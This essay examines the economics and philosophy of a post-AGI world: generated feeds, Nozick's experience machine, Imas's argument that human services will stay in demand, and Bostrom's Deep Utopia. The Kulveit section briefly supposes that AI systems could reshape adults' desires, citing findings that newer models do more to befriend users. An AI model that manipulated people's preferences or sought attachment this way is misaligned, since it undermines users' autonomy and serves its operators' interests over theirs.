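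Downloads of the app fell by almost half in January 2026, and in March OpenAI announced that it would close it. Users had found the clips a novelty, and many people call such material "slop". But generated video does well enough when mixed with other videos. In late 2025 the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and judged that 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown were AI slop.

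Nobody has yet published a good trial of what generated feeds do to people. The failure of one app is weak evidence about the long run, because its clips were a few seconds long, expensive to make and the same for every viewer. A generator that adapted to each person could exploit the same weakness in viewers that today's feeds do, with far more material.

### Would people choose a simulated life?

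People drift into three hours of scrolling without deciding to, but the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a case in which they would have to choose. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he described an experience machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that it was all really happening.

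Nozick expected readers to refuse, and gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, but someone floating in a tank is not brave or kind or anything else. And the machine would confine us to a reality that people had made. He used the example to argue that how life feels from the inside is not all that matters. If he was right, most people have a considered preference against at least the purest kind of degenerate outcome.

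In a study the philosopher Dan Weijers published in 2014, 84% of 249 people asked a version of the question refused to connect. But people might refuse because they dislike upheaval or fear that the machine would break down. Felipe De Brigard had tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they had been living in the machine all along by mistake, and could either stay or return to their real lives.

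| What students learned about their real life | Share who would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that much of the resistance to Nozick's machine is attachment to the life one already has. If people cared about reality above all, nearly everyone should leave in every version. His sample was small, at 72 students, but half of those given the Monaco version turned down a fortune to stay where they were, which shows how strong the attachment is. Yet about half would also leave a pleasant and familiar life merely because it was not real, so reality matters to people too.

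Weijers tried to remove the starting point by asking about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with most of his best experiences in the machine. The stranger now had to choose one for good. Respondents split almost evenly over which would be best for him.

The method of delivery also matters, and people seem much more willing to change themselves than to leave the real world. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven reported in 2018 that about three in ten people would enter the experience machine, just over half would take a pill that gave them similar experiences, and nearly nine in ten would take a pill that improved their abilities.

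These answers are about imagined tanks and pills, and people are bad at predicting what they would do. Still, the surveys suggest that people with tolerable lives are unlikely to move suddenly and in large numbers into simulated pleasure. They give less reason to rule out a gradual move. If people defend whatever life they are used to, someone who has grown up with an AI best friend and a feed made for her alone may defend that life too. The answers of De Brigard's students would then predict her choice better than those of Nozick's readers.

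### Reading fever and other false alarms

People have worried about new entertainments before. In the late eighteenth century, German critics complained that a "reading fever" was ruining the young. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and at the cinema. The psychologist Amy Orben, who recounts Preston's study in a 2020 paper, thinks each new technology starts the same cycle of alarm and hurried research.

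Past false alarms are a good reason to doubt the latest one, but the alarm about television, which still fills half of Americans' leisure time, was not clearly false. Television's effects depended greatly on what was on. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2008 that early access to television had not lowered American children's later test scores and may have raised them slightly. In Italy, however, Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei compared towns that received Silvio Berlusconi's light-entertainment channels earlier or later in the 1980s. They found that people who had watched the channels as children grew up to be less interested in civic life and did worse on cognitive tests.

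Novels and broadcasts were also the same for everyone, so a society had time to learn how they held people's attention. That is harder with a feed, which adjusts to each viewer within minutes and changes every week.

People do adapt, though sometimes very slowly. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and only about 11% do now, after sixty years of research, taxes and advertising bans. Social media use may have started to decline sooner. A 2025 Financial Times analysis found that time spent on it worldwide peaked in 2022 and had fallen by almost 10% by the end of 2024, with the largest drop among young people. It did not fall in North America, and some of the young people who cut back elsewhere may just have moved on to something else.

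### Limits, pledges and better machines

People addicted to their phones have easier ways to restrain themselves than most other addicts have had. Phones come with time limits, and other apps make the user wait before opening TikTok. Yet few people use the limits on their own phones, which they can usually override at once. Participants in the trial by Allcott and colleagues consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones, and people who don't expect to give in to temptation won't bother to guard against it.

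Personal limits can't solve the students' problem with TikTok either, because each student would still be leaving alone. They would have to agree to leave together. Some American parents have made this kind of agreement about smartphones through Wait Until 8th, a pledge not to give children one before the end of eighth grade, when they are about 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in a child's grade have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. More than 145,000 families have joined. At least 37 states have also restricted phones in schools, and Australia has banned children under 16 from the main social media platforms.

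AI itself could help by serving people's considered preferences. An assistant could go through a user's feed for her, pick out her friends' news and the guitar lessons, and stop after 20 minutes because she had asked it to on Sunday. Something like this already works on a small scale. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published an experiment in which a browser extension used a language model to reorder people's feeds on X, without the company's cooperation. When it moved hostile political posts down, users felt slightly warmer towards the other party within ten days.

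Kirk and colleagues also found that people liked the colder, more businesslike versions of their AI more over time. A company that trained its models on users' opinions after a month might build something quite different from one that used their opinions after five minutes. But it would have to accept making a worse first impression, which is hard when users can switch to a rival in seconds. A company paid for each minute of use would have even less reason to try, so much depends on whether users or advertisers pay for assistants in an abundant society.

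## An economy of human services: the case for a mundane future

The new students who texted each other became less lonely, while those who chatted with an AI "friend" did not. That company was free, but if people will also pay to deal with a human, many could still earn a living after machines take over all other work, and the future could look fairly ordinary. Imas makes a detailed case for this in *What will be scarce?* (2026). He is an economics professor at the University of Chicago and also works on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind.

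Imas begins with Starbucks. Making coffee is easy to mechanise, and for several years the company automated more of it and tried to run its cafes with fewer staff. It then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each shop. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and good seats had led more customers to stay. One chain's change of plan is weak evidence, but it illustrates the relational sector, the part of the economy where buyers pay partly for a human's involvement. Imas also includes nurses, teachers, therapists, tailors and clergy in this sector.

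### What happened to farming

In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and fewer than 2% do now. Farming became a smaller part of the economy because it became so productive. Machines made food so cheap that families could eat more and still spend a smaller share of their income on it, while workers moved into factories and then into services. Economists call this shift structural change.

Part of the explanation is income elasticity, which measures how much spending on something rises as income rises. If a family's income goes up by 10% and it spends 3% more on groceries and 15% more in restaurants, the elasticities are 0.3 and 1.5, and restaurants take a growing share of the budget. Prices matter too. Haircuts have become more expensive relative to shirts, for much the same reason that American health care has, and people who keep getting haircuts spend more of their money on them.

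In a 2021 paper, the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimated that income effects account for over 75% of structural change, and price effects for only about a quarter. This helps Imas, because it means that human services could take a growing share of spending even if they did not become relatively more expensive. His technical note uses the same family of demand functions, which in simplified notation give:

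log(H/M) = a + (1 − s) log p + e log C

H is spending on human services, M is spending on machine-made goods, p is the price of human services relative to machine-made goods, C is real income, and a reflects tastes. s measures how easily machine-made goods can replace human services, and e is positive if richer people spend a larger share of their budgets on human services. AI would raise both p and C. If s is below 1 and e is positive, H grows faster than M. If s is above 1, perhaps because a robot nurse is nearly as good as a human one, the rise in p by itself shifts spending toward machine-made goods.

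Nobody has measured s or e for the relational sector. Comin and his colleagues studied agriculture, manufacturing and services, but "services" includes many things, such as banking, that most customers would happily get from a machine. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that economists need a "Manhattan Project for data".

For now he relies on how rich people spend. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer households spend relatively more on things that take a lot of labour to produce. But restaurants employ waiters partly because robots can't yet do the job well, so we can't infer from a large restaurant bill how much the diner is paying for human company.

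### Wanting what others can't have

Imas also has to explain why people wouldn't eventually have enough human services, as they do with bread. He draws on the French thinker René Girard, who argued that people want things partly because other people want them. Imas adds that they want a thing even more when others can't have it. Such desires are hard to satisfy because there is always someone else to compare oneself with.

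In *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarasz (2023) tested the idea with real purchases. They offered people a T-shirt or an art print made for the experiments, and varied how many others would lose the chance to buy it.

| Participants | What the researchers changed | Effect on offers |
|---|---|---|
| 118, in a laboratory | Dice rolls shut out one to three people in each group | Median rose from $2.50 to $5 |
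| 274, in laboratory auctions | Dice rolls shut out one to three people in each group | Average rose by $0.78 |
| 446, online and anonymous | Three strangers, rather than one, risked missing out | Average rose from $3.67 to $4.35 if the strangers wanted the print at least as much |
| 100, online and anonymous | A random 40% would miss out, rather than nobody | Median rose from $4 to $6 |

The taste for exclusion is common but far from universal. In the third experiment, offers did not rise when participants knew that the strangers wanted the print no more than they themselves did. When the strangers wanted it at least as much, 51% of participants offered more as more strangers risked missing out, 29% offered the same and 20% offered less.

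Imas's essay reports that exclusion roughly doubled what people would pay, and that anonymity rules out showing off as the motive. But the doubling comes from the first experiment, in which participants watched others lose their chance. The effects in the anonymous experiments were smaller, though still substantial.

These results alone don't favour human workers, because machines can make exclusive goods too. A company could sell a robot-made vase and promise never to make another. Imas and Graelin Mandel therefore asked people to bid on art prints described as human-made or AI-made. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of human-made prints but only 21% to that of AI-made ones. Imas thinks buyers assume that an AI could always produce another. The exact figures are uncertain, because his essay doesn't give the number of participants and he told Patel that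 the number of copies made no difference for AI prints.

Other experiments find that people care about an AI label on art even when they can't see a difference. Columbia Business School describes a pretest with 28 images, half of them AI-made, in which people generally could not tell them apart, though many felt sure they could. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) found that people valued work with an AI label less, even when the AI had only helped a human artist. Columbia Business School's *Why AI art leaves us unimpressed* reports five further studies in which people felt less awe at art they believed an AI had made.

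But a lower opinion of AI work doesn't always affect what people will pay. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the opening of a short story, telling some that a human had written it and others that an AI had. Those told it was AI-written rated it lower, but they gave up as much money and effort to read the ending as the others did. The human premium may be larger for a painting that only one person can own than for a story that anyone can copy, in which case it would protect painters better than novelists.

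Exclusivity also poorly explains demand for most of the jobs on Imas's list. A collector may value a painting more because nobody else can have it, but few patients feel that way about a nurse. Care, education, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans, by Imas's count. The future of these jobs depends on whether people want human attention for its own sake, which the T-shirt experiments did not test. Where exclusivity drives spending, someone has to go without, however rich everyone becomes. An economy that grew mainly by selling exclusivity would encourage the rivalry that led half of the Harvard respondents to choose a lower income in order to be ahead of others.

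### One household's budget

Suppose a household spends £80 a week on goods that machines will soon make without human help and £20 on human services. The price of the automated goods then falls by 90%, and the household buys three times as many of them. They now cost £80 × 3 × 0.1, or £24, which leaves £76 of the household's £100 for teachers, cooks and masseurs, nearly four times as much as before.

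The result depends mainly on assuming that the household only triples its purchases. If it bought ten times as much, it would still spend £80 on automated goods and have nothing extra to spend on human services. At twelve times as much, it would spend £96 and could no longer afford the cleaner. Hardly anyone wants ten times as much bread, but people might want ten times as much medical treatment or entertainment, particularly if machines keep inventing better kinds. The household could also spend the £76 on land, energy or computing power, which Imas agrees may take much of people's income.

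The example also assumes that the household still has £100 to spend. Suppose that all the money originally went on wages, and that everyone who used to make the goods now works in services. There are then five times as many service workers but only 3.8 times as much money to pay them, so average pay falls by 24%. They are still much better off, because most of what they buy costs a tenth of what it did. But £24 of every £100 now goes to the owners of the machines, and households can keep spending £100 only if that money comes back to them through dividends, taxes or the owners' spending on services. Patel worries that it won't, since the owners could invest it in factories where machines build more machines, without creating any demand for human services.

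### Convincing machines and customers without money

A machine that supplied warmth convincingly would push s above 1. Imas thinks people need human approval so deeply that a service would lose its value if they learned no human was providing it. The student trial partly supports this view, since the AI friend's more empathetic replies still didn't relieve loneliness. But if customers can't tell the difference, sellers have a strong incentive to pass machines off as people, and Imas expects "provenance certifiers" to become a profession.

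People's preference for human services could also weaken. Someone who has had a patient AI tutor since the age of four may see no reason to pay for a human one. Imas raised this possibility in his conversation with Patel, and suggested that evolution might preserve the preference because people who prefer other people are more likely to find a partner and have children. He said this was not a prediction. But habits can change within a single generation, much faster than people evolve.

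People also need an income before they can buy anything. Imas accepts this and says his account works best in rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the change. Poor countries that depend on exports could lose their customers to machines without getting any of the profits. Workers in rich countries might not do well either. American telephone operators gradually lost their jobs to automatic switching between about 1920 and 1940, and mostly ended up in worse-paid work.

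Governments could hand out money, but Imas fears that people living on a basic income would be at the mercy of whoever held office. He sees some advantage in giving everyone shares in the machines instead, since shareholders have property rights. But it is hard to know which companies' shares to give them.

If the machines belong to a few people, the relational sector might consist mostly of their staff. If 1% of the population owned everything, each owner would have to hire 99 people to employ everyone else. Imas replies that the wish for status is hard to satisfy, so the rich will keep finding new services to buy. He concedes that time sets some limit, since a billionaire can attend only one dinner at a time. Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. Imas expects the rich to spend more if the return on investment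 falls, but that might not happen for a long time.

Even if the owners did hire everyone, this would be an odd sort of normality, because people would depend on a patron's favour, as courtiers did at Versailles. Collier's warning about societies where standing depends on whom you know would fully apply. If ownership were widely shared, the same taste for human service would instead lead people to teach, feed and look after one another. The ordinary future that Imas describes depends on who owns the machines as much as on what people like.

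### Will new inventions crowd people out?

Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, doubts that human services can keep a large share of the economy. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he first shows how they could. He imagines people whose well-being is:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Suppose K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 units of well-being and human services at most 1, so people in this example care only mildly about human services. But the number of humans is limited, so suppose L stays at 1 while K grows. Prices are proportional to the value of one more unit, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human services. When K is 5, people spend 52% of their money on human services. When K reaches 10, they spend 99% on them,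 because one more machine-made good is worth almost nothing.

Trammell thinks this model wrongly assumes that the kinds of things machines can make will stay fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers' share of spending stayed close to zero. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today because rivals kept inventing other drinks. Very capable machines could invent new goods much faster than people have. Hubmer's research also supports this objection. He found that labour's share of American income fell even though the rich favour labour-intensive goods. Technology had found new uses for capital faster than rising incomes increased the demand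 for labour.

Human services also take up the customer's time. An hour spent with a human storyteller can't be spent on something that may be far more entertaining, and getting richer doesn't add hours to the day. Trammell thinks people who prefer driverless taxis wouldn't take a taxi with a driver even if it were free. This competition for time is a serious problem for Imas's forecast, because Americans already spend half their leisure time on television, which needs very few performers for each viewer.

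Imas objects that singers are the wrong comparison and uses doctors instead. A doctor fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and talks to patients. If machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient, and patients would pay extra for a human to do this, the doctor's job would be relational. He also argues that today's rich are a better guide than medieval lords, because they can buy cheap machine-made alternatives and still often choose human service. Trammell answers that nobody can yet choose the goods that AI will invent.

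Trammell is right that today's spending is limited evidence. Imas's wider definition weakens the Mongolian example, because teaching and nursing have grown into huge professions while singing has not. But no machine has ever been able to replace a schoolteacher, so the growth of teaching doesn't show how many parents would insist on a human if one could.

The two economists also disagree less than they seem to. Imas doesn't claim that labour will keep its present share of income, about 60%, and a mundane future doesn't require it to. If the economy grew twentyfold and labour's share fell to 5%, total wages would still be about 1.7 times today's. In Restrepo's (2025) model of AGI, some kinds of work may remain exclusively human even as labour's share of income approaches zero. Most people could then have jobs while earning very little compared with the owners of machines.

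### Economics for a world that stays the same

In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that economists modelling the economy after AGI change one or two numbers and assume that the rest of society will stay the same. They assume, for instance, that only humans consume things, although AI systems might own property and spend money on their own goals. They also take property rights for granted, although these rights hold only as far as a government is willing and able to enforce them.

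Many economists expect comparative advantage to keep people employed. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him because typing would take time away from surgery. But an AI system can be copied when there is more work to do, so the opportunity cost of its time is only the price of running another copy. Human pay could then fall so low that hiring people isn't worth the trouble.

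Kulveit's point about preferences matters most for the relational sector. Parents can easily change what a five-year-old wants, often by explaining consequences or showing the child something new. He thinks AI systems far more capable than adults might change adults' wants as easily. In that case s and e would depend partly on what the systems, or the companies running them, led people to like. This possibility is not remote, since Kirk and colleagues found that newer AI models already do more to befriend their users. Kulveit suggests the law might have to protect adults' minds somewhat as it now protects children's.

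He criticizes an earlier essay by Trammell and a paper by Daron Acemoglu, not Imas. He calculates that if a forecast ignores ten crucial questions and has a 60% chance of being right on each, it holds in only 0.6% of possible worlds. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because it treats the questions as independent and assumes that a wrong answer to any one would overturn the forecast. Still, Imas treats the preference for humans as a basic part of human nature, and the relational sector would shrink if that preference weakened.

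### A future that stays ordinary because change is slow

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect an ordinary future for another reason, which doesn't depend on people preferring human service. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI and adapt to it, though they expect its effects to be large.

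"AI as Normal Technology" separates progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from the much slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors. Testing slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used American tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

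Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. Imas thinks such jobs will be temporary, and that the lasting ones will be those where the customer wants a human. If Imas is right, lasting work will look more like nursing or teaching than supervising AI systems.

Events since the essay appeared have supported its claims about slow adoption more than any expectation that AI itself would improve slowly. Within nineteen months, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. That doesn't contradict the argument about adoption, because a proof doesn't need a building permit or a hospital trial. Imas told Patel that in analyses of the American labour market, such as those by the Budget Lab at Yale, you had to "squint to see anything happening", apart from slightly weaker hiring of junior software developers. That was an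 early reading, and faster adoption would probably show up first in entry-level hiring.

In early 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested 14 AI models and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. This supports their case, since poor reliability is a good reason for a hospital or bank to wait before adopting AI. But in a joint essay of November 2025 with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, they had agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Their argument is therefore mainly about the years before machines can do nearly everything, and applies much less to life under abundance.

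Licensing rules and legal liability may keep some lawyers and judges in work for longer, whether or not people prefer dealing with a human. Trammell expects these barriers to be temporary too, because political systems that let AI do the work would outcompete those that don't. But even a few decades of slow adoption would make Imas's forecast more likely to come true, because governments would have time to spread ownership of the machines before most people lose their wages.

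## Bostrom's solved world and redesigned human nature

Imas's forecast holds only as long as people keep wanting other people's attention. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the fullest account so far of a utopian outcome, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a future in which people could choose their own desires.

Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed in 2024. He is best known for *Superintelligence* (2014), about how advanced AI could go wrong. In *Deep Utopia*, he supposes instead that people build superintelligent machines safely, govern them well and share what they produce. He does not forecast this. In Levy's *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’* (2026), an interview for WIRED, Bostrom says the book starts from "the postulation that everything goes extremely well". When Levy objects that the United States would not share the abundance with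 everyone, Bostrom answers, "You might be right."

### Five kinds of utopia and one child

Bostrom arranges utopias in a sequence, each of which removes more of people's reasons for doing things. The first kind has better government and culture, which could be feminist, Marxist or something else, as Daniel S. Smith notes in a Times of Israel blog. Bringing up a child is a good test of how many of those reasons each kind of utopia removes.

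| Kind of utopia | What changes | What parents no longer need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Government and culture | Laws are fair and customs are kind | Shield the child from war and injustice |
| Post-scarcity | There is plenty of nearly everything | Go without so that the child can eat |
| Post-work | Machines do the jobs | Earn a living, or prepare the child to earn one |
| Post-instrumental | Machines do almost everything better, including what people now do for themselves | Feed, comfort and teach the child |
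| Plastic | People can alter their bodies, minds and wants at will | Feel any loss at not being needed |

Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockaigne, a post-scarcity world where the sky rained cheese. Cuthbertson points out in *AI and the meaning of life* (2024) that anyone with a full fridge and a delivery app more or less has this abundance, but few of them think they live in paradise.

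In a post-work world, parents lose their jobs but are still useful at home. Bostrom calls this "shallow redundancy" and considers it a fairly minor problem. He told Levy that spending half one's waking hours on work one doesn't enjoy or believe in is "like a partial form of slavery".

"Deep redundancy" begins in the post-instrumental world. Today, a father reads bedtime stories partly because his daughter needs to hear words and to calm down. If a machine met both needs better, Bostrom writes, he would be "slightly harming" her whenever he insisted on some "DIY parenting". Exercise and language study would lose their point in the same way, because tiny robots could condition people's muscles while they slept and a machine could edit Sanskrit into a student's brain overnight.

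The daughter may still want her father, because he is the one she has a history with. According to 김 (2026), *가까워지는 잉여 인간의 시대… ‘인간적 유토피아’를 찾아서*, a review in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, Bostrom thinks people would care about shared history and loyalty even if a perfect substitute existed. But in a plastic utopia, someone could edit the daughter not to miss her father and the father not to mind.

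Even this "solved world" would leave positional goods scarce, since two billionaires can't both own the longest yacht. They could still want more money, but they couldn't earn it, because nobody would pay for their work.

### What people might do there

Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, he asks whether people would become "contented pleasure blobs" if they no longer had to pay rent or brush their teeth. His book offers five "rings of defence" against this outcome.

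Bostrom starts with pleasure, which he says might turn out to be the most important thing. He thinks people dismiss it because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress, and that they might change their minds if they could sample the pleasure advanced technology would offer. That pleasure would require altering the mind, because an ordinary brain gets used to most pleasures, and the drugs that overwhelm it tend to damage the rest of a person's life.

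Bostrom then adds "experience texture," meaning that the pleasure comes with something worth attending to, such as a beautiful landscape or a mathematical truth. Ordinary people can already enjoy a Bach cantata. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines people going further by editing themselves to have the taste of a great literary critic, then to appreciate art as far beyond us as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. Someone who lived long enough might exhaust even that. Bostrom suggests that humbler pleasures renew themselves, so that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on your 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one from a century earlier.

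People could also do activities for their own sake and set artificial goals to structure them. Golfers aim to get the ball into the hole with a club, and because using the club is part of the goal, a machine that dropped the ball in would not help them. Setting such goals requires no new technology, and climbers already walk up mountains that a helicopter could reach.

Some people will find such purposes fake, so Bostrom looks for ones that come from outside the person. Suppose a grandson wants his grandmother to have what she wants, and she wants him to play the fiddle at her birthday. He has a real reason to practise, and no machine can do it for him, because she wants him to be the one who plays. Religious rituals and family traditions work similarly, since a robot can't fast on your behalf. Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, adds the example of a wedding speech, which disappoints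 the couple if an AI wrote it, even if it is good.

Alexander finds some of this gimmicky. In his version of the argument, one person pledges to be miserable unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the friend can make a difference by climbing it. The grandmother's wish isn't a gimmick, but it is fragile because, if she can edit her wants, she could stop caring who plays. If her grandson knows this, he may wonder why she doesn't.

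Bostrom also expects people to notice "quiet values", such as honouring ancestors or giving a life a beautiful shape. He compares these values to stars, and urgent needs and disasters to the sun that hides them in the daytime. But pensioners and leisured aristocrats have had few urgent needs, and most of them did not learn to notice these values.

For the nearer future, Bostrom proposes a culture that teaches leisure. Schools would teach children to enjoy conversation, nature, art, games and spiritual life instead of training them to be productive. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, finds this part especially persuasive and values its historical examples. The lack of such an education could explain some discouraging results. The Americans who received $1,000 a month had gone to schools that prepared them for jobs, so it is not surprising that they didn't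 know what else to do with their free time. But schools can't instil whatever a government likes, as the Emirati attempt to produce enterprising citizens showed.

According to The AI Philosopher's *Nick Bostrom’s AI Utopia Sounds Like Hell to Me*, Bostrom told a New York Times podcast in late 2026 that we could learn from people who already seem to live well without jobs. His examples were young children and retired people with enough money and perfect health, who travel, play golf and see their grandchildren. Retired people's contentment supports his view, but the hours they spend watching television make a leisure culture look less appealing.

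Only lasting bliss and superhuman taste depend on altered minds. Ordinary people could use games, crafts, rituals, promises to one another and better schooling as soon as they had the time, and a society that used them well would be enlightened rather than utopian.

### Choosing what to want

People can already change their desires a little with drugs. Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, makes many users think about food less often. It also reduced alcohol cravings in a 2025 trial by Christian Hendershot and colleagues of 48 people with alcohol use disorder. In a May 2024 poll by the health research organisation KFF, about one in eight American adults said they had taken a drug of this type.

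A man who takes semaglutide wants crisps, but he also wants not to want them, which philosophers call a second-order desire. The drug weakens his appetite for crisps, so his choices come closer to the preferences he holds on reflection.

People are choosier about other changes. Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin reported in 2008 that young, healthy people were much more reluctant to take a drug that improved traits they saw as central to who they were, such as being at ease with other people, than one that improved their memory. But the difference disappeared when an advertisement presented the drug as enabling people to be themselves rather than as enhancing them.

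If people can easily and thoroughly edit themselves, their present wants will be a poor guide to how they eventually live. Those wants will matter mainly because they govern the first edits. After each round, people will choose the next edits based on their new wants. Each version of a person might approve of the next, while the first would be horrified by the last. Bostrom makes a similar point about improving the world, which he compares to a face. Removing a wart improves the face, but continued improvements may produce one that nobody likes.

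The man who scrolls when he would rather play his guitar could weaken the feed's pull on him and change nothing else about himself. If most people made only this kind of change, an enlightened society would be much more likely than today's time diaries suggest, because people would do what they say they want to do. They might also carry on much as before, as Leech's "transnormalism" predicts.

Others would enhance their minds, first with a better memory, then with a sense of harmony no human has had. This path leads to Bostrom's utopia. We can say little about daily life there because our present minds are too limited to understand much of it.

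Or people could edit themselves to be content with very little. *The Economist* began its April 2024 review of Bostrom with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who is immortal and controls his own virtual world. To avoid boredom, he uses software that gives him new passions at random. One is carving table legs. He has made 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

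Contentment would also end some rivalries that growth can't. If one of the billionaires stopped wanting the longest yacht, both would have what they wanted, but each would prefer that the other change.

Peer fully endorses his passion for table legs, but that doesn't settle whether his life is degenerate, because the software gave him the endorsement along with the passion. Any test of what he would endorse on reflection therefore has to specify which version of him does the reflecting. The version before the edit is the better judge, because if the edited version decided, any edit that made him approve of it would pass. By this standard, a life of small satisfactions wouldn't be degenerate if someone chose it after thinking hard about it, as some monks do, but it probably would be if they reached it through a hundred small edits, each made on a tired evening.

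Contentment is also easier to enter than to leave. A curious person keeps editing themselves, but once an edit leaves them perfectly content, they have no reason to make another. Suppose each edit has a 2% chance of doing this. The chance that they stop within 100 edits is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The 2% is invented, but even a small risk adds up over centuries of editing. Peer's random changes of passion protect him from this, and others might arrange something similar, such as a date on which their old wants return and they have to choose again.

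The order of the edits therefore matters. Someone who first makes herself more patient and better at seeing through her own excuses will choose later edits more carefully. If she first removes her dissatisfaction, she loses the feeling most likely to make her reconsider. Starting with dissatisfaction is also more appealing than one might hope, because people usually seek help when something hurts.

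All of this assumes that people choose their own edits. Parents, governments or companies might choose for them, and a company that profits from a desire would have little reason to let its customers remove it.

The most familiar objection to utopia is that people would get bored. In a plastic utopia, where people can edit their own minds, they could switch boredom off. Nobody would have to feel bored, however repetitive their activities, so the prediction no longer counts against it. A critic can still say that such a life would *be* boring, whether or not anyone felt bored. Bostrom takes this seriously and compares a life without further growth to a kaleidoscope, which follows fixed rules but never runs out of patterns. This disagreement is about values, so studies of bored people can't settle it.

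Evidence about boredom still applies to people who can't or won't edit their minds. The young Saudis who described *tufush* could not turn it off, and anyone with free time in the first decades of abundance may not be able to either.

### Would people like us be there at all?

The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, thinks it quite unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, at peace and in control of a solved world for long. He would rather know what more capable creatures would do in it. He also expects values to change greatly, and thinks Bostrom mostly asks what would suit people like himself, academics in rich Western countries. The book offers little to someone who cares about honour, conquest or having a vast number of descendants.

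Hanson's remark about values is partly unfair, since Bostrom gives ancestors and tradition an important place. Conquest is hard to fit into anyone's utopia, because somebody has to lose. Hanson's doubt about control is more serious. If he is right, Bostrom's question about what would be good still stands, but the answer may never apply to anyone. Competition could also determine which edits to human nature spread, whatever the people making them intended.

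Ginevra Davis reaches a similar conclusion by considering what people would choose. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, she argues that a plastic utopia would mostly be home to new forms of life and non-biological minds, and that humans who lived to see it would want to change. She finds it odd that Bostrom, who helped found an organisation to promote human enhancement, writes as if humans would keep the desires they evolved on the savanna.

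Bostrom concedes much of this. He told Greenberg that a life that made sense in a solved world would differ significantly from familiar human existence, and might mean giving up some values. He could also reply that unaltered humans have to decide whether to start, so it is reasonable to begin with what they care about. Davis's objection is stronger against the enlightened society, whose members are supposed to remain recognisably human. Once plastic technology exists, that society lasts only if most of its members keep declining to use much of it.

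Hanson quotes another reviewer's complaint that the book surveys every possible answer instead of making specific predictions. Bostrom says he never meant to argue for a thesis. He wants to prepare people who may one day have to decide what the future should be like, and to put them in a generous and open-minded mood. That is a fair defence, but readers will learn almost nothing from the book about how likely a utopian outcome is.

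### Sport, meaning and being useful

Alexander complains that Bostrom includes several short stories but sets none of them in utopia. He thinks such a story would test whether the parts of utopia fit together, though he isn't sure he could write one himself. Trouble makes for good stories, so a good life might make a dull novel. Still, he has found places where the parts don't fit. Weightlifting, for example, is exciting because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from your genes and routine exactly what you would lift in two years, there would be little reason to hold the contest. And if everyone had a robot body, the richest competitor would buy the best one and win.

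Chess survived machines that play better than people, but a machine that can reliably predict the winner is a bigger threat to a sport. Competitors would need to agree to give up some knowledge and equipment, just as golfers agree not to throw the ball.

Alexander likes Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse can really die. He asks what should happen if she changes her mind on the way down and calls for help. Rescuing her would mean the danger was never real, but otherwise a utopia would let someone die who was begging to live. He suggests that arguing over such rules could give people something to do, since some political questions would still be unsettled.

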